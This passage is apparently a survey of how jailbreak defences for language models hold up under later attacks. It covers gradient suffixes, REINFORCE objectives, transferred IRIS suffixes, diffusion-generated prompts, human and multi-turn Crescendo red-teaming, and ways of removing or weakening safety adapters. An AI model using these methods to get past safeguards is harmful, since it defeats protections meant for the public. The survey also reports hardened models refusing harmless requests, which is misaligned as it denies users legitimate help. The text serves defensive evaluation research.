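Judge errors aside, an attack success rate is a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, because it counts only the requests for which one particular search found a working input. If some suffix breaks a model on all 100 requests but the search finds it for only two, the reported rate is 2% even though the model is vulnerable on every request. Hardening can lower the reported rate by removing the working inputs or by making them harder to find, and the rate alone doesn't show which happened.

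GCG, the usual gradient attack, is a fairly poor search method. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) used it to optimise one suffix for each of 50 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, then tried every suffix on all 50. The safety classifier Llama Guard 2 judged the replies. When each suffix was used only on its own request, GCG succeeded 34% of the time on Llama 2 and 2% on Llama 3. The single best suffix, used on all the requests, succeeded 88% and 18% of the time, which would be impossible if GCG had found the best suffix for each request. Part of the gain is luck, since they chose the best suffix using the same requests they scored it on, and restarting GCG with ten random seeds gave very different suffixes.

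The other weakness is GCG's target, because a model can write the compliant opening that the attack aims for and then decline. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GCG pushed the probability of the chosen opening on Gemma 7B above 60%, but the model still finished with a harmless answer. A better search wouldn't help, because it would only make that opening more likely. Circuit breakers are particularly likely to benefit from this weakness, as they are meant to act after a harmful answer has begun.

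### Changing the target

Ben Thompson and Michael Sklar attacked the circuit-breaker models within days of their release. In a post, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, they reported that the Llama 3 version was "moderately vulnerable" when the attack aimed for a different opening to the model's reply, one that began with the first step of the answer. They found it highly vulnerable to a second attack, guided by the model's internal activations, even when they required the prompt to read fluently.

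A commenter on the post *breaking circuit breakers* objected that the opening had been tuned and evaluated on the same single request. The reply was that it was only the fourth opening tried. The commenter also argued that a defence should be judged by how much extra work it causes attackers, and that it has done very well if they need four times as many GCG runs per success, with a hand-picked target each time. Both points seem fair. One case is enough to show that a weakness exists, but not how large it is.

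The post also tested the models on a sample from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 4% for Llama 3 to 38.5%. The hardened model refused, for example, a request for help getting Covid treatment "without breaking the law". Some of the measured resistance to attack may therefore come from the model refusing more borderline requests in general.

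Thompson and Sklar published the second attack later that month in *FLRT* (2024). It searches for a prompt that makes the model imitate a copy of itself fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and penalises text that reads like gibberish. With GPT-4o as the judge, it succeeded on more than 93% of AdvBench requests against Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B, and on 95% against Phi-3, where the prompts were less fluent. Those models had ordinary safety training and no hardening adapter. Thompson and Sklar reported only that the circuit-breaker model had not been robust in initial experiments.

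#### Rewarding any harmful answer

Geisler and colleagues isolated the effect of the attack's target by keeping GCG's search but replacing the fixed opening with a score from a judge model. This steers the attack towards whichever harmful reply the model is most likely to produce. They call the objective REINFORCE, after the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind it. The attacker needs gradients from the model. Geisler and colleagues ran GCG with both the original and the new objective on the 200 standard HarmBench requests, scoring one reply per request with HarmBench's judge.

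| Model | GCG, fixed opening (%) | GCG, REINFORCE objective (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2 | 23 |

Circuit breakers removed about 94% of the successful attacks on Llama 3 with the old objective, but about 68% with the new one. The defence still helps substantially, but far less than the first measurement suggested. Simko and colleagues' smaller run of the same attack supports this.

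The abstract of Geisler and colleagues' paper gives the rise as 2% to 50%, but the two figures cover different sets of requests. The 2% is for all 200 requests, while the 50% is only for those on which an attack had already broken the undefended Llama 3, whose harmful answers then served as starting points for the attack on the hardened model. The figure comparable to the 2% is the 23%.

In a smaller experiment on 50 requests, they ran plain GCG with target openings chosen to suit the model. It succeeded against the circuit-breaker model 14% of the time, compared with 50% for REINFORCE. This seems consistent with Thompson and Sklar's description of the effect of such openings as "moderate".

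The REINFORCE attack optimises the score of HarmBench's judge, and the same judge then determines whether the attack succeeded. This probably inflates the success rates, because the search can exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. Geisler and colleagues checked randomly chosen replies and saw no systematic problem, but they note that circuit-breaker models often start to stutter late in a reply. HarmBench's judge and StrongREJECT disagree most on replies of this kind.

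### Reading the activations

An attacker with the weights can also use the model's activations to guide an attack without computing gradients. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that replaces words in a request with near-synonyms whenever doing so brings the model's activations closer to those of harmless requests. A second language model checks that the meaning stays the same. The attack adds no suffix, so the prompt is usually only slightly longer than the original.

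They used 159 standard HarmBench requests and scored the responses with HarmBench's judge. The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Template" is the adaptive attack that combines a long prompt template with a search over tokens, and RR marks the circuit-breaker models.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | Template | LatentBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 79.9 | 94.3 | 88.1 | 75.5 |
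| Mistral 7B with RR | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.9 | 0.6 | 91.2 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3 8B with RR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 22.0 |

LatentBreak is the weakest of the four attacks on the undefended Mistral but the strongest on all three hardened models. The hardening works best against attacks that were well known when its developers built it, as one would expect if some of the protection is specific to the form of the attack.

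This is unsurprising for R2D2, which trained only on GCG suffixes. It is harder to explain for circuit breakers, because they are meant to be triggered by the harmful answer however the request is worded, and LatentBreak changes only the wording. When a model represents a request as harmless, it may also represent the answer slightly differently, far enough from the training examples that the adapter disrupts it less. Mura and colleagues did not test this explanation.

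In the same results, circuit breakers cut the template attack's success rate on Llama 3 from 91.2% to zero, and LatentBreak broke the hardened model on only about nine of 159 requests. LatentBreak has up to 30 rounds per request and stops at the first success, so its success rates are not single-attempt rates.

LatentBreak has a smaller advantage over text rewriting than Mura and colleagues imply. In their own tests, PAIR and TAP, which need no access to the weights, broke R2D2 on 57.2% and 78.6% of requests. The paper's claim that LatentBreak achieves higher success rates against R2D2 than other leading attacks holds only when a filter blocks prompts that contain improbable stretches of text. With the filter set to block 0.5% of harmless prompts, PAIR dropped to 20.7% and TAP to 18.8%, while LatentBreak stayed at about 21%. GCG, AutoDAN and the template attack dropped to zero.

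### Suffixes made on the undefended model

Most hardened models are adapted from a public model, so an attacker can often work on the original even if the hardened weights are secret. Huang and colleagues developed the IRIS attack for this case. Using gradients only from the ordinary Llama 3, it searches for a suffix that makes compliance likely and suppresses the refusal direction. They then appended the best single suffix, unchanged, to new requests.

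On 50 held-out AdvBench requests, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge, the suffix succeeded 74% of the time against Llama 3 with circuit breakers and 90% against Mistral with circuit breakers. On HarmBench, it succeeded 25% of the time against the Llama 3 version. Huang and colleagues compare this with the 2.5% that GCG achieves with full access to the hardened weights. An attacker who could try 50 different suffixes per request reached 65%.

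The gap between 74% and 25% shows how much a result depends on the requests tested. AdvBench requests resemble one another, so the held-out ones are similar to those used to find the suffix. HarmBench is the stricter test, so its 25% deserves more weight.

Some transferred suffixes fail against circuit breakers. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a model trained to write GCG-style suffixes by the hundred. Its developers used the public scripts to train circuit breakers on Llama 2 7B Chat, then attacked it with up to 200 suffixes per request, all written for the original model. The attack succeeded on none of the 100 requests in their test set and on ten of the 520 in AdvBench (1.9%). Llama 2 is already hard to jailbreak, and these suffixes imitate GCG instead of targeting refusal directly, so the result doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues'. It suggests that circuit breakers reliably stop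 ordinary GCG-style suffixes, even in large numbers and on a model that Zou and colleagues had not used.

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) describes images optimised by gradient to jailbreak Chameleon 7B, a model that handles text and images in one network. Circuit breakers trained only on text also protected against these images.

### More than one reply

Most of these tests score a single reply per prompt, generated by picking the model's most likely token at each step. Real users get randomly sampled replies and can ask again. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found that generating one reply takes less than 0.01% of GCG's compute, so an attacker can draw many replies with little extra compute. They tested five attacks, including GCG, REINFORCE and PAIR, on the first 100 HarmBench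 requests, with StrongREJECT as the judge. One of the four target models was Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers.

Sampling more replies raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same total compute, or matched the old rates with up to 100 times less compute. These are the largest gains across all the models and attacks, so the gain for the circuit-breaker model may be smaller. The safety ranking of the models also sometimes changed. Many optimisation methods had little effect on how harmful the replies were, which again suggests that the search is the weak part of these attacks.

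Fair comparisons need to fix the number of tries. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), which tests circuit-breaker, LAT and CAT adapters on Llama 3, does so with an expected success rate. If an attacker collected $m_b$ replies to request $b$ and the judge rated $k_b$ of them above a harm threshold $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen replies is harmful is

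$$\mathrm{EASR}_b(n,\tau) = 1 - \binom{m_b-k_b(\tau)}{n}\Big/\binom{m_b}{n}$$

Suppose five of 100 sampled replies are harmful. One reply picked at random is harmful 5% of the time, and ten different replies picked at random include at least one harmful reply about 42% of the time. A hardened model with a 5% attack success rate per reply is therefore not very safe against a user who keeps trying.

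### CAT, LAT and MixAT

Outside researchers have used their strongest white-box attacks mainly against circuit breakers. They have tested CAT and LAT mostly with plain GCG. In some of these tests, GCG broke the released models more often than the developers had reported, but its success rate stayed at 15% or below.

CAT has also reduced attack success in other researchers' tests. When Fu and Wang used it to train Llama 3.1 8B, GCG's average success rate fell from 11.2% to 3.4% and BEAST's from 20.8% to 4.4%. MixAT's released models also did well in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

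These low rates call for some caution, because plain GCG also succeeded only 2% of the time against circuit breakers before Geisler and colleagues changed its objective. CAT, LAT and MixAT all train the model to make a compliant opening unlikely, and plain GCG tries to make that opening likely, so these defenses may look stronger against it than against an attack that accepts any harmful reply. But they also teach the model to refuse instead of breaking down mid-answer, and the refusal might hold up better. Xie and colleagues did clearly defeat LAT by using the model's weights to remove its refusal direction.

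### Does an embedding attack matter?

A defender can reply to Schwinn and Geisler that nobody can run an unbounded embedding attack on a served model. Users send text, which the provider's software converts to embeddings, so they cannot submit a vector that matches no token. On this view, failing the test does not matter in practice for a served model.

Embedding attacks do require access to the model's weights, but that doesn't justify the original claim. Zou and colleagues included the embedding attack among their ten tests and counted its low success rate as evidence of robustness. It would have been strong evidence if the attack had been thorough. Each token has an embedding, so every text suffix of a given length is one point in the space that an unbounded attacker searches. A model that withstands the full search therefore withstands every suffix of that length. If the search does break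 the model, that proves much less, because the point that breaks it may not correspond to any text.

Text attacks also succeed more often than the first evaluation suggested. A user could type the REINFORCE suffixes, LatentBreak's reworded requests or the IRIS suffix, and an attacker needs weights only to find them. IRIS doesn't need the hardened weights, so a company that keeps its adapter secret but builds on a public model remains exposed. Keeping weights secret works best for a provider whose model has no public relative.

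If the hardened weights are public, the attacker can run the embedding attack, so the reply no longer holds. But the attack then adds little danger, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, as Qi and colleagues did in six gradient steps, and get a model that complies with ordinary requests. In the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, Thompson and Sklar's side agreed that fine-tuning is enough for an attacker who only wants blocked output from an open model. They wanted prompts for other reasons. For open weights, then, an embedding attack is mainly useful for measurement, and the property that matters is resistance to fine-tuning.

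There is less evidence on that property. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering harmful material out of pretraining data, used circuit breakers as a baseline because an earlier benchmark had found them the best available method for resisting tampering. It also tested a version that combined circuit breakers with latent attacks at six layers. The two versions performed about equally well overall, though the combined one tended to resist some input attacks more strongly. These results support combining the methods to defend against jailbreaks, but they give little reason to expect LAT to stop someone from retraining the model.

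The table lists the main re-evaluations. In the embedding, IRIS, LAT and CAT rows, the earlier rate comes from the defence's developers. In the REINFORCE and LatentBreak rows, it comes from the same study as the later rate, and is the rate for plain GCG and for the best of the other white-box attacks, respectively. In some rows, the two rates come from different judges.

| Hardened model | Later attack | Earlier ASR (%) | Later ASR (%) |
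|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Embeddings, Schwinn and Geisler | 9.6 and 15.7 | over 80 points higher |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | Embeddings, Simko and colleagues | 9.6 | 90.2 (29.3 with StrongREJECT) |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | REINFORCE, Geisler and colleagues | 2 | 23 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | IRIS suffix, Huang and colleagues | 2.5 | 25 (65 with 50 suffixes) |
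| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | LatentBreak, Mura and colleagues | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | LatentBreak, Mura and colleagues | 1.6 | 23.9 |
| R2D2 | LatentBreak, Mura and colleagues | 8.8 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT | GCG, Yu and colleagues | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | GCG, Zhang and colleagues | 5 | 15 |

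## Later attacks through the chat interface

An attacker without a model's weights can only send it messages and read the replies. Circuit breakers looked strong against such attacks in 2024, when PAIR broke the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B on 7.5% of requests. Later studies gave attackers more attempts per request or let them hold whole conversations, and most of the hardened models tested failed on more than half of the requests.

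### Human red-teamers

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) evaluated four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B against experienced red-teamers, people who test models by trying to make them misbehave. Two were the released circuit-breaker and LAT models. The third used DeRTa, which trains a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer, and the fourth was Gray Swan's Cygnet.

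The red-teamers worked in an ordinary chat window. They could choose among three temperature settings, but they couldn't see the model's probabilities or write the start of its replies. One person had up to 30 minutes for each of 240 HarmBench requests. If that person got only a partial answer, a second person started from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, a third could try. GPT-4o then checked every success the reviewers accepted.

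For comparison, the team ran six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, with HarmBench's default settings. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the attacks succeeded.

| Hardened model | Any of the six automated attacks | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| LAT | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DeRTa | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Cygnet | 0.0 | 70.4 |

Li and colleagues did not run the automated attacks on Cygnet, so its attack success rate of zero comes from the circuit-breaker paper. Even so, the automated results predicted the human results poorly. Cygnet looked stronger than plain circuit breakers under automated attack but did worse against human attackers. LAT and circuit breakers differed by less than two points under automated attack and by 24 points under human attack, although different people may have attacked different models.

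The gap between the two columns can't be attributed to human ingenuity alone, because the automated attacks each had a single turn, while the red-teamers could hold a conversation, start again and vary the temperature. Nearly 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but no group of red-teamers was limited to one turn, so the study can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of using human attackers. Li and colleagues caution against a one-to-one comparison.

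Even so, the human rates are probably underestimates. GPT-4o rejected about 12% of the circuit-breaker jailbreaks that reviewers had accepted. Successful attacks on the circuit-breaker model took 13.9 minutes on average, less than half the time allowed, and a real attacker who wants one answer rather than 240 could spend days on it.

The red-teamers reported that certain words seemed to send the circuit-breaker model into gibberish, after which they had to restart the conversation. They got further by rewording requests to avoid those words and by building up slowly. One called direct requests and aggressive pressure "pretty much unusable" against it. The LAT model instead cut its answers short and then refused everything. Tricks that reverse the meaning of a request hardly ever worked on it, though they had worked well on Cygnet. Red-teamers disagreed about using fictional framing against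 LAT, with some finding the model more resistant to it than usual and others relying on it to break the model.

Several of them disliked the hardened models as products. One wrote that a general medical question could trigger the gibberish. Another, who compared all the models, wrote that they were too safe to be worth using.

### What one attempt leaves out

An attacker can keep writing new prompts as well as asking for new replies to an old one. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) gives the chance that at least one of $N$ independently generated prompts succeeds as

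$$1 - (1-\alpha)^N$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that a single prompt does. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1%. An evaluator who tries one prompt will almost certainly record a refusal, while an attacker who tries 2,000 will succeed about 86% of the time.

A single success rate also doesn't show how $\alpha$ varies between requests. Suppose two models each comply with 2% of all attack prompts. If the first has an $\alpha$ of 2% on every request, 100 independent attempts will break about 87% of requests. If the second always complies with 2% of requests and never with the rest, 100 attempts will break the same 2% as one attempt. Only a curve of success rate against the number of attempts would distinguish the two models.

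### Prompts from a diffusion model

The 2025 study plotted such curves for several attacks. In one, a diffusion model works back from a harmful answer to a prompt. Hu and colleagues later built DAT on this attack. The study used LLaDA-MoE, a public diffusion model without instruction tuning, to generate 64-token prompts. The diffusion model never interacts with the target, so the same prompts can be used against every model.

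The attack produced 2,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. A fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge scored the replies, and a request counted as broken if any reply scored above 0.5. On the circuit-breaker and LAT models, the attack's success rate rose much faster with the number of attempts than that of earlier attacks. Hardened models needed more prompts than undefended ones, so training had lowered $\alpha$, but not to zero.

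The table gives the final attack success rates, in percent, for Llama 3 8B and three hardened versions of it. The MixAT model is the version that was also trained on GCG suffixes. "PGD" here is a gradient attack that searches over blends of tokens and then converts them to text. Best-of-N resubmits the request with random character changes, such as scrambled letters inside words and random capitals.

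| Attack | No hardening | Circuit breakers | LAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 70 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| PGD | 13 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| AutoDAN | 59 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| PAIR | 25 | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Best-of-N, 2,000 attempts | 100 | 77 | 6 | 2 |
| Paraphrases, 2,000 attempts | – | 41 | 59 | 20 |
| Diffusion prompts, 2,000 attempts | 100 | 100 | 98 | 88 |

GCG, PGD, AutoDAN and PAIR all remained weak against the hardened models, even though the researchers ran them directly on each target. PAIR had only 20 attempts per request, so its comparison with the diffusion attack isn't equal.

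The paraphrase row is a fairer check. An uncensored version of Llama 3 reworded each request 2,000 times, with instructions to keep its meaning. This broke LAT on 59% of requests and circuit breakers on 41%, more than any of the four attacks above. So a good part of the hardened models' apparent strength came from how few ordinary rewordings earlier evaluations had tried. Hu and colleagues similarly say that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to changes as simple as translating a request or putting it in the past tense. They attribute this to training that covers too little of the range of prompts people might write.

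The number of attempts explains only part of these results. Best-of-N also had 2,000 attempts, and it broke circuit breakers on 77% of requests but almost never succeeded against LAT and MixAT. LAT and MixAT train the model to refuse altered requests, whereas circuit breakers rely on detecting the harmful answer. Simko and colleagues had found that the circuit-breaker adapter disrupts altered versions of a harmful text less than the plain version, which may partly explain why Best-of-N worked against it.

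#### How far to trust the high rates

Taking the worst of 2,000 replies also multiplies the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand would count about 86% of requests as broken on a model that never did anything harmful. The Best-of-N results show that this isn't happening with ordinary refusals, since the same judge flagged only two requests in 100 on MixAT after 2,000 replies each. The diffusion prompts are harder to judge because they don't have to preserve the original request, and some of the published examples ask for something close to it instead. The judge then has to decide whether a fluent answer to a related question counts as a successful attack.

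The researchers repeated the test with HarmBench's judge, and separately with HarmBench's requests and the StrongREJECT judge:

| Test | Circuit breakers | LAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT judge | 100 | 98 | 88 |
| JailbreakBench, HarmBench judge | 91 | 82 | 45 |
| HarmBench, StrongREJECT judge | 87 | 89.5 | 68.5 |

The results for circuit breakers and LAT are reliable. MixAT is the most robust of the three, but how robust is unclear because its attack success rate falls by almost half with a different judge.

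The paper also describes the attack as orders of magnitude more efficient than competing attacks. That comparison counts the compute used to write the prompts but not the compute used to run the target model on them. Someone with an open-weight model can run 2,000 prompts at home for very little money. But a company serving the model might notice one account sending 2,000 variations on one forbidden subject, and could limit them.

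The attack depends on a good diffusion model. With Dream, which trained on about a thirty-fourth as many tokens, success fell to 39% on circuit breakers, 5% on MixAT and 3% on LAT. Diffusion models with instruction tuning also wrote poor attacks, so the researchers suggest that developers could release only the tuned versions. This may not help for long, as the strong base models are already public. According to the same paper, follow-up work in 2026 raised success further by training the diffusion model to prefer harmful prompts. (The follow-up is *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*.)

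Unlike IRIS, the attack doesn't need a public model related to the target. With 100 attempts per request, it jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-5, a commercial model from 2025, on 53% of requests.

### An attacker that learns

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports another very high attack success rate against circuit breakers. Its attacks broke most of the 12 defences tested more than 90% of the time. The attack on circuit breakers used reinforcement learning. An attacking language model with no safety training sends a prompt, receives the reply and a score, reasons about both and tries again, for five rounds. Each request gets 32 such sessions, and the scores from all of them are used to update the attacker's weights, so that it learns which approaches work. The attacker is also given the method section of the defence's paper.

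This attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, because an attacker that trains on a score can learn to fool the scorer. In another of their experiments, the attacker had fooled the scorer by repeating a string over and over.

The attack needs more than the target model's text replies, because its score combines HarmBench's judge with the probability the model assigns to a chosen harmful answer. Anyone running an open model can compute that probability, and some commercial services provide it, but an ordinary chat window does not.

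Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of circuit breakers to training on a fixed set of known attacks, as some other defences do. This doesn't describe the method well, since circuit breakers train on harmful answers and need no attacks. They add that only training with attacks optimised inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and then only against the kind of attack used. CAT and LAT train this way, but Nasr and colleagues did not test them. The diffusion results are consistent with this limit, because LAT optimises perturbations of the activations at every round and still failed against reworded text.

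### Automated conversations

The best-known automated multi-turn attack is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). It opens with a harmless question on a related subject, then refers back to the model's own answers and moves a little closer to the goal each time. In the automated version, one judge model decides after every reply whether the attack has succeeded, a second checks that verdict, and a third looks for refusals. If the target refuses, the attacker deletes the question and the refusal from the conversation and tries another wording, up to ten times.

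In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran the multi-turn attack Crescendo against Llama 3 8B and its circuit-breaker version, with 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals. The attack succeeded in 64.2% of attempts against the original model and 54.2% against the hardened one. That is a relative reduction of about 16%, whereas circuit breakers had cut the average success of single-turn attacks by about 90%.

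The adapter's effect varied by goal. The success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for instructions on making an incendiary weapon, but only from 83.3% to 75.0% for a phishing email, and it rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for instructions on illegally modifying a firearm. These figures are rough. A rate of 7.1% is impossible with 20 attempts, so the count must have excluded some attempts, and the automatic scorer's results didn't always match the researchers' own judgment of what counted as a successful jailbreak. For their detailed analysis, they therefore used five conversations they had conducted by hand.

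### Why conversations get through

Li and colleagues suggest that the training data is the cause. Developers mostly train refusals on short, single-turn exchanges, and defenders who add adversarial training also use single-turn attacks. The model is therefore trained on few examples of refusing in the middle of a conversation.

Bullwinkel and colleagues favour an explanation based on the conversation's content. No question in a Crescendo conversation resembles a harmful request. By the last turn, the model has all the context it needs to produce the harmful answer, but it still represents that answer as ordinary text.

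They tested this by taking the final harmful reply from each of their five conversations and changing only what came before it. They trained a classifier on the circuit-breaker model's activations at layer 20 to tell harmful answers from ordinary ones, using the single-turn data that had trained the circuit breakers. It was right on 99.9% of held-out tokens. They then measured what share of the final reply's tokens it labelled harmful when that reply followed:

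- the full conversation, which gave a low share;
- the same text pasted into a single user message, which gave nearly the same share;
- the conversation with the model's earlier replies hidden from the final one, which raised the share in some cases and hardly changed it in others;
- a direct request for the harmful content, which always raised it a lot.

The second result rules out one simple version of the training-data account, in which the turns themselves confuse the model. If that were true, putting everything into one message should have restored its defences. But the one-message version still generally worked as a jailbreak, so the attack depends on the words and hardly at all on the chat format around them. An attacker using this version would have to supply the model's half of the conversation.

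The central argument for circuit breakers is that a harmful answer produces much the same activations however the attacker obtained it. In this test, an identical answer produced activations that looked harmful after a direct request and mostly harmless after a conversation. There is no particular reason to expect an adapter that learned to recognise the first kind to react to the second.

Five conversations is a small sample, and the researchers chose them because the attacks had succeeded. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the classifier was trained on single-turn text, so it may be responding to some other difference between that text and a long conversation. In the firearm example, adding earlier turns didn't sharply reduce the share of harmful tokens, possibly because the circuit-breaker data contained nothing similar.

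A broader version of the training-data explanation could still be right. The training set contained few harmful answers that followed a long, innocent lead-in, whether the lead-in was one message or several. If that is the problem, adding such examples should help.

### Retraining on conversations

Lu and colleagues tried this with several defences, starting from SafeMTData, a set of 1,680 conversations in which an attacker works towards a harmful goal and the model eventually refuses. They used these conversations directly for refusal training. For preference training (DPO) and circuit breakers, they added harmful replies to the attackers' questions. The fifth row of the table shows their own variant of circuit breakers.

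The table gives results for Llama 3 8B in percent. The first three columns are attack success rates, and the last two are refusal rates on two test sets of harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Training | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | OR-Bench refused | PHTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 8.0 | 13.7 |
| Refusal training | 19.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 22.0 | 57.3 |
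| DPO | 17.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 17.3 | 41.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 |
| Lu and colleagues' method | 16.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 |

ActorAttack and SafeMTData come from the same earlier work, so ActorAttack is close to the training data. RedQueen and Crescendo are better tests of generalization, and attack success fell sharply on both. On Mistral 7B, circuit breakers with the same data cut RedQueen's success rate from 49.5% to 11.5% and Crescendo's from 40% to 12%.

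Plain refusal training worked about as well against these attacks as circuit breakers. That suggests the conversations in the data mattered more than the choice of method, which supports the broader training-data explanation. It doesn't refute the content-based explanation, because the added conversations also contain many harmful requests split into innocent-looking pieces. A cleaner test would train one model on the conversations and another on the same text flattened into single messages.

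The improvement made the models refuse many more harmless requests. With circuit breakers, Llama 3 refused 36% of those in OR-Bench, up from 8%, and Mistral refused 55%, up from 4.3%. Lu and colleagues' own method avoided the increase on OR-Bench for Llama 3, but it still doubled refusals on PHTest. Both sets consist of single requests, so they don't measure whether the models also refuse more often in long conversations about sensitive but harmless subjects.

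Crescendo succeeded against the original Llama 3 only 34% of the time in these tests, compared with 64.2% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, which used different goals and scoring. The remaining 10% success rate is therefore not directly comparable with their 54.2%. Lu and colleagues also report only automated attacks, and the red-teamers of 2024 did far better than automated attacks on every model they attacked.

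## Releasing the hardening as a separate adapter

Developers can merge the adapter into the model's weights before release, or release it as a separate file that users attach to the original model. The CAT versions of Zephyr, Llama 2 and Phi-3 were released as adapter files. Users can usually tell the two forms apart by download size, because a merged model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, many times more than an adapter.

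The model does the same arithmetic whether the adapter is merged into its weights or loaded separately, so it should behave the same apart from rounding. With a separate adapter, though, a user may forget to load the file or may attach it to a version of the base model it wasn't trained on.

Numerical precision is another possible mismatch. *MIXAT* reports that Zephyr models trained at higher precision lost no robustness when compressed to 4 bits afterwards, and ALO-ASR fell by 2.5 points for CAT and 7.5 points for MixAT. The paper did not test the reverse case, which a downloader could easily create by attaching an adapter trained on a 4-bit model to the full-precision model.

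Merging the adapter into the base model only prevents people from leaving it out by accident. Someone who wants the unhardened model can download the public original, and anyone with both models can subtract the original weights from the merged ones to recover the adapter's update.

### Turning the adapter up or down

A separate adapter also lets the user choose its strength. Write $\Delta W$ for the adapter's whole update to one matrix, the product $BA$ times its constant. The user multiplies it by a number $\lambda$ before adding it:

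$$W = W_0 + \lambda\,\Delta W$$

The MixAT paper writes this as $W_0 + (\lambda A)B$, with the names of the two thin matrices swapped. At $\lambda = 0$ the model is the original, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the trained model. Values above 1 move the weights further in the same direction, beyond where training took them. Changing $\lambda$ requires no retraining, and users can also do it with a merged model after recovering $\Delta W$ by subtracting $W_0$.

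The MixAT paper tested $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25 on Zephyr 7B, using one adapter trained with MixAT and one with CAT. Attack success fell as $\lambda$ grew, and it fell faster for MixAT. Above 1, both models refused so many harmless requests that their helpfulness dropped sharply. The paper recommends values between 0.5 and 1.0 for MixAT, which gave good robustness with little loss of helpfulness.

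How much the model loses depends on the test. At full strength, the main MixAT model for Zephyr matched the original on multiple-choice questions, but its MT-Bench score fell from 61.4 to 54.3 out of 100, and the share of XSTest questions it answered fell from 98.8% to 74.0%. A user who finds the hardened model too cautious may therefore want to try a strength of 0.5 or 0.75 before abandoning the adapter. The experiment covers only one small model, so the best range for another model might be quite different.

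### Adding a safety adapter to a task adapter

Many people who download an open model also attach a task adapter, which someone has trained for, say, legal questions or a particular writing style. If they attach a safety adapter as well, the software adds the two updates:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{task}} + \Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

Some papers call this concatenating the adapters. Placing the thin matrices of two rank-16 adapters side by side gives one rank-32 adapter whose update is exactly this sum.

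Each adapter learned its update without the other present, so the sum may do something that neither adapter does alone. Suppose a layer's input and output each have two numbers, and the updates are

$$\Delta W_{\text{safe}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{task}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the first input number signals a harmful subject and the second signals an instruction worded like the task's training data. The first output number pushes the model towards refusing, and the model refuses if the adapters raise it by at least 1.

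A harmful request worded like the task data has the input (1, 1). The safety adapter alone raises the first output by 2, so the model refuses. The task adapter alone lowers it by 1.5. Together they raise it by only 0.5, and the model complies. On an ordinary task request, with input (0, 1), the safety adapter adds nothing, so the combined model does the task as well as with the task adapter alone. A test of the task would not reveal that the model complies with the harmful request.

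The two updates in the example respond to perpendicular inputs but still cancel, because both change the same output. Mou and colleagues found that safety adapters overlap little with the input directions the original model uses most, but low overlap alone wouldn't prevent this kind of interference. A real network also has many layers, so a task adapter in an early layer changes the activations that a safety adapter receives in later ones.

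#### The fusion experiment

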